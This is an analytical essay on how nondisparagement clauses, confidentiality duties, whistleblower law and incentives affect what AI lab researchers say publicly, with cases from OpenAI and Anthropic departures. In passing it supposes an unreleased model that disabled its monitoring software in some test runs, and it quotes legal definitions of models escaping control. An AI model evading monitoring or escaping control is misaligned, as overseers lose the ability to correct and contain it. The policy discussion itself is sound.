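| What the leaver got for signing | Equity she had already earned | A cash payment |
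| Who promised not to criticise | The leaver | Both sides |
| Whether the leaver could mention the agreement | No | No |
| What the leaver could still report | Anything, to a government agency | Crimes, regulatory breaches and disclosures that British whistleblowing law protects |
| Help with legal advice | None offered | Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer |

The first row is the most important. If Nanda had refused, he would have gone without a payment he hadn't yet received, whereas an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing most of what she had earned over several years. Severance agreements with both a nondisparagement clause and a secrecy clause are common. One startup founder in the LessWrong discussion said he had been given two template letters, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, and both contained these clauses. Companies use them mainly because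 a dismissed employee may attack the company in public, and answering would mean revealing private details about her.

Worry about complaints over a dismissal justifies a much narrower promise than the one Anthropic asked for. A company could limit the promise to that subject and let the departing employee say they had made it. Nanda's clause covered any "disparaging or untrue remark", so it applied to accurate criticism of Anthropic's safety work for the rest of his life.

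McCandlish's statement caused a second argument. He wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka answered that the agreements he knew of were perfectly clear, because they forbade people to mention them. The text Nanda published supports Habryka, at least for that agreement, since it clearly required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not denying that it had ever offered a secret agreement. He may not have known what the individual agreements contained.

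McCandlish also said that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the promises not to criticise it against anyone who raised safety concerns. Readers asked whether it would still enforce them against other criticism. At Nanda's request, the company had released him from both the ban on criticism and the requirement to keep the agreement secret.

He first used that freedom to criticise Anthropic fairly gently. He said he was broadly a fan of the company, had recommended its safety jobs to friends and would consider going back. His main criticism was that it seemed too willing to push AI capabilities forward, and so worsen the race between labs, without explaining its position clearly enough in public. He also thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak when he signed, and hadn't seriously considered refusing to sign and giving up the money.

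In Nanda's case, the agreement suppressed at most one moderate criticism of Anthropic's strategy. People with harsher criticisms may have had more reason to refuse the money, and we can't tell from one person's experience what the others held back.

### How much did the OpenAI agreement forbid?

Former staff disagreed about what they had promised. Besides the ban on disparagement, they had agreed not to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with employees, possible recruits, suppliers or investors, among others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted this as a ban on nearly anything that might make the company less valuable. On that reading, a former employee could breach the agreement by writing a paper in favour of strict regulation, because it might lead investors to pay less for OpenAI's shares.

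Hilton thought this reading was wildly wrong. He thought the clause was meant to stop people who left from taking OpenAI's staff and business partners with them, as similar clauses do in many industries. The post's defenders replied that the wording was very broad and that "interference" in contracts often means anything that harms a business. They added a note about Hilton's objection and said they weren't confident he was mistaken.

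Hilton's narrower reading fits the clause better, because OpenAI would hardly have needed to forbid disparagement separately if the ban on interference already covered everything that might harm the company. But former employees would still have reason to worry under this reading. One commenter gave the example of a test report that rated OpenAI's models as more dangerous than its competitors'. The writer could say that she meant to inform the public and not to harm OpenAI's reputation, but an arbitrator might not agree.

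When Barnes signed the agreement, she had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI could sue her for saying something true.

### Would it have held up?

*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement would not be enforceable. A contract generally requires each side to give something in return for what it gets. OpenAI asked departing employees never to criticise it and offered only equity they had already earned, so it gave them nothing new in return.

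OpenAI could have answered that the equity had always come with a condition. The papers people signed when they joined stated that they would lose their units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. The dispute then depends on the meaning of "general release", which in ordinary legal use is a waiver of claims. A recruit who agreed to sign one had agreed to give up lawsuits, and could not have guessed that OpenAI would add a ban on criticism years later. *Call for Attorneys* is seriously limited, however, because it relies on general principles of contract law and press reports, without the contract itself or any research into Californian law.

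A commenter on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* suggested that a departing employee could have her own lawyer write a plain waiver of claims and send it to OpenAI within the 60 days. This would arguably meet the condition without any promise of silence. The commenter wasn't a lawyer, and anyone who tried this would have risked losing her equity if the waiver didn't count as a "general release".

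Another commenter in that discussion said that some laws offered help. A California law protects people who disclose conduct they have reason to think is unlawful. That covers harassment, but not a complaint that a company is developing AI recklessly, unless the recklessness is also a crime. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, has ruled against separation agreements with nondisparagement clauses. It based its reasoning on workers' right to organise, so the ruling may not cover a researcher who wants to warn the public.

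The best evidence on enforceability comes from Barnes, who was advised by a lawyer that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially on a strict reading. OpenAI has since given up the promises, so a court will probably never decide the question.

### Why a doubtful clause can still keep people quiet

A departing employee had to decide what to do before she could know for certain whether the agreement was valid. Suppose she has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is only a 5% chance that OpenAI would take it and not have to give it back. Her expected loss from publishing a critical essay is $100,000, and she gains nothing financially even if the essay does some good. Most people would also pay something to avoid the worry.

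OpenAI could also leave her out of the next share sale without suing her, and she would then have to bring the case. The agreement sent disputes to private arbitration, where the loser generally paid the winner's legal costs. This would help a leaver who won, but one who had already lost her equity could owe OpenAI's legal costs too if she lost the case. Even if she won, the arbitrator's decision wouldn't bind a court or another arbitrator, so the next leaver would face much the same uncertainty.

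The secrecy clause made OpenAI's threat harder to assess. A departing employee couldn't ask former colleagues whether they had signed, what their lawyers thought or whether OpenAI had ever carried out the threat. Altman's main defence was that it never had. But people who signed didn't know that, and OpenAI would seldom have needed to carry out the threat if nearly everyone signed.

Some people keep promises even when nobody can force them to. Barnes said that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. It had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. She thought signing had probably still influenced her a little, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information. Evaluators have more reason than most people to care about that reputation. If Barnes had broken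 a doubtful promise to OpenAI, other labs might have wondered whether she would keep her promises to them.

Hilton was more sceptical about the effect. Suing a former employee over a safety warning would have made OpenAI look extremely bad, so he thought the effect depended mainly on how constrained each person felt. Some may have felt very constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause among the legal text. Critics replied that even an unlikely lawsuit is frightening when it could cost more than a person owns.

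### What the disclosures prove

The documents show that OpenAI had a powerful way to stop former employees from criticising it, and the emails show that it pressed people to accept. Neither shows how many criticisms this prevented. By one count, more than 500 people may have signed, but some had no criticism to make, some would have kept quiet anyway to protect friendships or future jobs, and others had complaints based on secrets they couldn't have revealed in any case.

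The agreement probably had very little effect on warnings about AI in general, since OpenAI's own recruitment page for Leike's team said in May 2024 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

The ban also cannot explain much of what OpenAI's staff said while they still worked there. Piper reported that nobody she spoke to at the company had given much thought to the line in their joining papers about a general release, and the secrecy clause stopped former employees from telling them what it meant. Employees who were cautious in public before May 2024 must mostly have had other reasons.

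Leike is a partial counterexample even among people who left. On the morning of 17 May, before Piper's report appeared and before OpenAI had released anyone from the agreement, he wrote that the company had shifted away from a culture of safety. He may not have signed the agreement, or he may have decided that OpenAI wouldn't dare to punish him, which a less famous researcher could not have counted on.

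The secrecy of the agreement may have misled people more than the ban on criticism did. When former employees said nothing bad about OpenAI, outsiders could reasonably take their silence as mild evidence that they had nothing bad to say. If outsiders had known about the agreement, they would have given that silence much less weight.

### What the labs use now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that their standard agreements no longer include a nondisparagement clause. Anthropic also promised that any nondisparagement clause it did offer would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to say that the clause existed. It made this promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing dangerous models.

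Two cases from 2026 are consistent with those statements. Jacob Coxon criticised Anthropic's safety practices as he resigned, and the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn published an open letter against the company soon afterwards. This doesn't prove that neither company offered an agreement forbidding such criticism, because all four could have refused to sign one.

Both reforms apply to standard paperwork. A company can still negotiate a separate deal with a departing executive, and OpenAI explicitly left existing mutual promises not to criticise in force. Senior leaders are the most likely to have such deals, and they also know the most about how a company weighs safety against profit.

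The 2024 disclosures didn't cover Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and much less is public about what they ask of people who leave. Meta has shown that it will enforce a nondisparagement clause. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir about the company, because her severance agreement contained such a clause. The book wasn't mainly about AI, and the dispute brought it a lot of publicity, but the case still weakens Hilton's argument that a company would be too embarrassed to act.

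Unlike people who left OpenAI, staff at Google and Meta don't depend on company-run sales to sell their shares. For them, a nondisparagement clause is more likely to come with a severance payment that they can refuse. A recruit at any lab would benefit from asking for the departure papers before she accepts the job, while the company is still trying to hire her. Anyone who joined OpenAI before 2024 and asked to see the "general release" would have learned of the ban on criticism before she had any equity to lose.

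## Confidentiality duties and legal protection for those who warn

Nearly everyone at a lab signs a confidentiality agreement promising not to reveal non-public information. OpenAI's 2024 release letters let former employees criticise the company, but most still couldn't describe what they had seen there because their confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

Labs have good reasons to ask for confidentiality. A rival that learned how a lab trains its models could save months of work. Details of a lab's security would help thieves steal a model, and a full account of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. Even *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 letter calling for labs to be more open, supports protecting companies' trade secrets.

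The trouble is that the same agreement covers facts that would merely embarrass the company.

### What is left of a warning

Suppose a researcher finds that an unreleased model switched off its monitoring software in 30 of 200 test runs. The company's fix brought this down to 12, and managers still plan to release the model in three weeks. All of this is confidential. If she leaves out the confidential details, she can say only that she worries about labs releasing models they can't reliably monitor.

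When a researcher warns of a risk but confidentiality keeps her from disclosing her evidence, listeners can't tell that she has any, because they have heard the same warning from people who have never seen an unreleased model. Other researchers can't check her claim. Her employer can reply that it takes safety seriously and publish test results that support this, but she can't publish the results that don't.

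She could hint at more, for example by saying that something she saw at work frightened her. Her listeners would have to guess what it was, and some would imagine something worse than 12 failures in 200 runs. Confidentiality can therefore make a warning more alarming even though it makes it less informative.

Warnings about AI in general lose little, since the arguments for them are mostly public. Warnings about a particular model lose the most.

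### Barnes on what holds critics back

In a 2024 comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, listed the biggest forces against safety-related criticism of labs and put confidentiality first. She pointed out that confidentiality rules out any criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab. She thought her nondisparagement agreement had mattered less.

Barnes put labs' informal power second. A lab might become slightly less keen to work with a critic on research, or it might go as far as firing her colleagues or lying to other staff about her conduct. Barnes also mentioned that a lab could enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against people it disliked. This would be hard to detect, because researchers talk about their work with friends at other companies and few can be certain that they have never said too much. A lab that overlooks most small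 breaches but punishes a critic for hers can truthfully say that she broke the rules. When OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, outsiders had difficulty telling whether it was enforcing its rules selectively.

The third factor was researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Another commenter agreed that people in senior policy or evaluation jobs avoid attacking companies because they don't want to seem partisan. This wish has little to do with money or contracts, and a professor with no tie to any lab might feel it just as strongly.

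Barnes wrote that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, had felt unable to share their criticisms of labs honestly with more than a few trusted people. This is direct testimony of self-censorship, but it concerns criticism of labs, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Her ranking of the three forces is also one person's impression, and she offered no way to measure their relative strength.

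### The 2024 letter and the complaint to a regulator

The 13 current and former lab employees who published the "Right to Warn" letter on 4 June 2024 wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with them. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda was the only current lab employee to give his name. The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

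- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, enforce none, and never punish such criticism through vested equity;
- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let them raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

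The last request goes furthest, because it would let staff break their confidentiality agreements. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use that first. Until then, they wanted staff to stay free to go to the public.

The signatories also explained that existing whistleblower law didn't help, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts and many of the dangers they worried about weren't yet illegal.

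Some OpenAI insiders also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that protects American investors. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter sent to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024 on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from raising concerns with regulators. An SEC rule forbids companies from hindering people who want to tell the SEC about possible breaches of securities law.

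The OpenAI departure agreement that Vox published did allow reports to government agencies, but the complaint wasn't limited to that agreement. In a follow-up letter to Sam Altman in August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley also raised concerns about the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements (Grassley, 2024).

It is unclear what, if anything, the SEC did about the complaint. Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have helped only people with information to report to the SEC, so a researcher worried about pathogens would have had to describe the danger as something the company had misled investors about.

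### California's law

California was the first state to write whistleblower rules specifically for frontier labs. Its legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and killing someone. The employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with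 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

A covered employee may report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The company can't use a confidentiality agreement or any other contract to stop her. She needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

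The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That would help in the many cases where both sides have a plausible story. But it would probably not have helped the OpenAI staff who say they lost their jobs for being too open with METR and other safety groups, because the law does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to.

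Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report such dangers anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must share reports with its directors, but withhold a report from any director accused in it. This resembles part of what the 2024 signatories asked for. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that companies could probably work out who had used the channel, especially if only a small safety team had access to it. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify those employees.

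California's older law on reporting unlawful conduct still protects employees outside the covered group if they report to a government agency or a suitable person at work. SB 53 expanded what they can report by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and by requiring large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A software engineer with no safety duties is therefore protected if she reasonably believes that her employer has misled the public about a dangerous model and reports it to the attorney general.

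### How the bill shrank

An earlier draft of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and employees in any job. In early September 2025, legislators rewrote dozens of lines in a few days. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, asked Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, who had wanted the late changes. He said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name anyone. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had raised concerns about the economic harm and bad publicity they might suffer if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. He defended the result as a balance, arguing that if too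 many people qualified for protection, more of them would use it unfairly.

His argument would be stronger if the law protected disclosures to the press, but it protects only reports to authorities and to people inside the company. The state also exempts those reports from its public records law, so a contractor who told the attorney general about a dangerous model would put few trade secrets at risk. Labs give contractors important safety work, including trying to make models misbehave, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to see a danger first.

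Critics also object to the threshold of 50 casualties. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, overstated the difficulty when she said an employee would need a crystal ball to prove that a risk was large enough. The text of SB 53 also plainly covers dangers that haven't yet caused harm, although a table in the article that quotes her lists warnings given before any harm as unprotected. But a cautious employee may hesitate to give a warning if she thinks a model could kill 20 people, or if she can't estimate the number. And the law wouldn't cover a warning that criminals could direct a model to carry out an enormous cyberattack, because its definition includes only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

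The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible sum for a frontier lab. An employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat, because a court can award her damages and order the company to stop retaliating.

### Federal bills and European rules

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley and five other senators introduced in the US Congress in May, would protect more people and cover more dangers. It would cover contractors and former employees, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. It would protect reports about breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. People could report to members of Congress, among others. No employment contract could waive these rights.

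The bill has not become law. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, describes the Senate and House versions as still pending in 2026. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but would remove its wording about failing to respond appropriately to a danger. As the bill is drafted, an employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could call almost any response adequate. They also want the bill to mention equity. Suppose a lab illegally fires a researcher who earns $400,000 a year and has $2 million in unvested shares. If she is out of work for a year, the bill would give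 her double her lost pay, or $800,000 if pay means salary alone. She might also recover the shares, but the law on unvested equity is unsettled.

Congress could also weaken the protection Californian staff have now. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would override SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill omits the whistleblower protections that were in a June draft. SB 53's whistleblower section might survive, but the bill could remove many of the rules whose violations employees can now report.

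A 2019 European Union directive protects employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks covering relatives would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent.

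The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of EU law, so reporting a danger is not protected unless it involves such a breach. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab that ignored a grave danger might well be in breach. These rules do little to protect a researcher who works in San Francisco.

### A dangerous model and no broken rule

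Suppose a researcher who runs safety tests at a large lab in San Francisco becomes convinced that the lab's next model could guide a novice through making a pathogen that would kill thousands. Her managers have read her results and sincerely disagree with her conclusion. The lab has followed its own safety framework and published everything the law requires.

The researcher can tell her manager or a safety colleague with power to investigate, or use the company's anonymous channel. She can also take her test results to California's attorney general or a federal authority, whatever her confidentiality agreement says. Her protection is less certain if she goes to Congress, because California's SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority" and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the term may not include members of Congress.

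Her protection would be different if she had another job:

| Who reports the danger to the authorities | Does California law protect her now? | Would the federal bill protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at the lab | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, if the lab failed to respond appropriately |
| Lab employee with no safety duties | Only if she reports a breach of the law | Yes, on the same condition |
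| Independent contractor | Generally no | Yes, on the same condition |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | No | Probably not against the lab |

Neither law protects any of these people if they give the test results to a newspaper. The researcher can still tell the public that she thinks AI is dangerous. But if she reveals what the model did in her tests, the company can dismiss her and sue her for breaking the agreement.

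If her managers privately agreed with her but the company still published a summary saying that the model gave novices no real help, the summary would probably break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and any employee could report it. Because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models, a serious danger is now harder to hide legally than it was when the 2024 signatories wrote their letter. But the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so it offers much less help when managers honestly believe there is no serious danger.

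A report to the attorney general may also achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The attorney general can pass the report to the governor, legislators or federal agencies. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual summary of these reports, without names, from which the public might learn that someone had warned of a catastrophe but not which model the warning concerned.

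Private reporting lets an official check a claim about pathogens without publishing instructions for making them, and it limits the damage if the employee is wrong. The case for privacy is weaker if nobody who receives the report can act on it. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Their proposal is close to the fourth request in the 2024 letter.

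Barnes favoured another idea, which she credited to a researcher named Paul. A lab would mark certain public statements, and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to them. She thought it would suit promises to pause development at a given level of capability until certain safeguards were ready. If several employees flagged such a promise as false, outsiders would know where to start asking questions, without the employees having revealed any secrets about the model.

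## What researchers said after leaving

If lab jobs keep researchers quiet about risk, they should sound more alarmed after they leave. Checking this requires comparing what they said before and after leaving, but few had said anything specific while still employed.

### Hinton and the 2024 departures from OpenAI

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, and Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following spring. All three had spoken publicly about AI risk while still employed.

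| | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Told CBS in March 2023 that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity | Told the BBC in December 2024 that the chance of this within 30 years was 10% to 20% |
| Leike | Wrote with Ilya Sutskever in July 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction | Wrote in May 2024 that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to "shiny products" |
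| Kokotajlo | Gave AI an even chance, in November 2023, of being able to do nearly all remote jobs within about four years | Called OpenAI reckless in June 2024, and in April 2025 published a scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027 |

Hinton's estimate became more precise after he left, but his main change of mind came earlier. He had thought AI smarter than people was decades away until the language models of early 2023 persuaded him otherwise. When he resigned, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, so the job must have constrained him at least a little. He also said Google had acted very responsibly.

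Leike and Kokotajlo had both been alarmed about AI in general for years, and leaving OpenAI changed that very little, but they added criticism of the company. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he made only one specific complaint in that article, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The newsletter suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the accusations had so little detail. If so, Kokotajlo could give his opinion of OpenAI after leaving, but not most of his evidence.

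William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, gave more detail. He resigned in February 2024 and told a Senate hearing that September that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. An employee who said this on television would very likely have lost their job. His testimony is one of the clearest cases in which leaving a company allowed a researcher to disclose a fact about its conduct, though he testified about seven months after he left.

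Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AI that matches people at most tasks, left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for such AI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. One of his reasons for leaving was that the company's reviews had made it hard to publish on everything he thought important. Another was that he wanted to be less biased, and he wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day.

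Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in November 2024 and wrote in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He had said much less in public about his fears while he worked there. He may already have felt this way then, or he may have become terrified only after he left.

### February 2026

At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a published two-page letter that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he didn't give a specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. People at almost any organisation could write that, so the letter is little evidence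 of how dangerous he thought Anthropic's work was or whether he had been holding anything back.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay in which she compared the company's plans for advertising with Facebook's mistakes. CNN (2026) quoted her warning that the technology could manipulate users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She attacked her employer's business plan, which is much harder for an employee to do than warning about AI in general. But her essay had nothing to do with extinction, so grouping her with researchers who left over that risk would exaggerate how much those who left agreed.

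### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned on 8 September. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduced the thread in which he explained why. It made four main claims:

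- OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that improves itself, and neither was acting responsibly.
- People building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.
- Many at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how high the stakes were, while Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would be responsible.
- Many executives and senior researchers softened their words in the press and expressed fear in private.

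The last claim is the most relevant to self-censorship. If it is right, labs' leaders sound calmer about AI in general than they are. This fits Neel Nanda's advice that audiences should never assume a lab employee is saying everything she thinks. But Coxon named nobody and quoted no private remarks, so readers can't tell how much the leaders' statements differed from their views.

Coxon also thought cooperation was possible. He wrote that the break-in at Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American labs to agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

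Coxon was more cautious about Anthropic's record when Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Scoop* the next day. He said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, similarly notes that in the thread Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it faced, not fake. So when Coxon called Anthropic irresponsible, he was judging its decision to race at all, not revealing a broken promise he had kept secret while he worked there.

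Coxon's account suggests that his fear was recent. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises New York magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, including him. When he started, the work felt much like any other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Shortly before he left, he looked at what the next models were expected to do and realised he might really be afraid of them. He had apparently also signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", since Parekh names him, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, among more than a thousand researchers. If so, his public warnings went from mild to severe within about two months, probably in large part because his beliefs had changed.

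### Replies from Anthropic staff and from critics

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Two Anthropic employees replied publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

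Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

These replies weaken the idea that people must leave a lab before they can express alarm about AI. Hubinger gave a higher public estimate of the danger than most people who had resigned, and he kept his job. Coxon said Anthropic wasn't acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger said it was doing its best. Their disagreement, like the open letters, suggests that lab jobs discourage criticism of the lab more than they discourage alarm about AI. But people who think well of Anthropic may just be more likely to stay.

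Other responses were less sympathetic. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about the danger, which Forlini considered the most important question. This is a little unfair, since Coxon's thread proposed slowing down by agreement and perhaps a temporary ban, though it gave no details of either. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military uses of AI. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else.

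Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the frontier labs, accepted that Coxon meant what he said, but argued in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that the forecast was wrong. He thought AI that helps with its own development would run into the limits of people, organisations and the models themselves, and he considered the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He took cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks more seriously.

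Lambert also thought that many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, had lost touch with ordinary opinion because they worked among people who found extreme forecasts normal. If he is right, working at a lab can make people too alarmed. A researcher who absorbed her colleagues' fears would probably still have them after she resigned, so an alarmed statement from someone who has left may still reflect the lab's influence.

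### What giving up the shares shows

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. He left after four months and said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

The size of Coxon's grant isn't public. If it was $4 million over four years, with an eighth vesting after six months, he could have waited two more months, earned $500,000, and then resigned and posted the same thread. Someone faking alarm to get attention would have had good reason to wait, so leaving early is strong evidence that Coxon sincerely wanted to stop doing the work. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's departure agreement is similar evidence, since he put most of his family's wealth at risk.

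The evidence is slightly weaker for the rest of what Coxon said. People also give up shares because they are exhausted or dislike their jobs, and he gave his reasons in his own words. But he said he was leaving the industry altogether, which would rule out the obvious way for a pretraining researcher to earn the money back. His OpenAI shares are only a slight reason to doubt him. They might have given him a motive to hurt a rival of OpenAI shortly before its stock market listing, but he criticised OpenAI too, and said its staff understood the danger less well than Anthropic's.

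None of this makes Coxon's forecast more likely to be right than an equally sincere forecast by someone who lost nothing. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they sincerely but wrongly believed the world would end that October. Outsiders should judge Coxon's forecast by what he knew and how well he reasoned from it. He knew what Anthropic expected of its next models, which few outsiders did, but thousands of other lab employees had similar knowledge, and many of them drew milder conclusions.

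A researcher who has just given up his shares gains very little from advertising the company. That answers one objection from sceptics, reported by the Associated Press, that the labs talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. His warning may still be mistaken, and it may even have helped Anthropic's image, but he probably didn't write it to promote the company.

### Shaya Zarkesh on his own reasoning

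Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to work on training Claude to operate a computer, and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He left in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, describes how his views kept changing after he left.

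Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted careful people to build advanced AI. But anyone who believes that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals has a reason to keep it ahead, and so to accept compromises on safety when refusing them might let a rival overtake it. The more charitably Anthropic's staff view OpenAI, the harder they find it to justify moving so fast. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company an incentive to think badly of its competitors.

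He found the same incentive in himself. He had been proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to think that the work might have made the world worse. He wrote that even while he was questioning Anthropic's effect on the world, he "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Over the next three months he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists, and was surprised by how much his view changed.

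Zarkesh's account directly supports motivated belief rather than self-censorship, because his opinion changed gradually after he left the company. He may also have censored himself somewhat, since he already had reservations when he left and waited three months to publish them.

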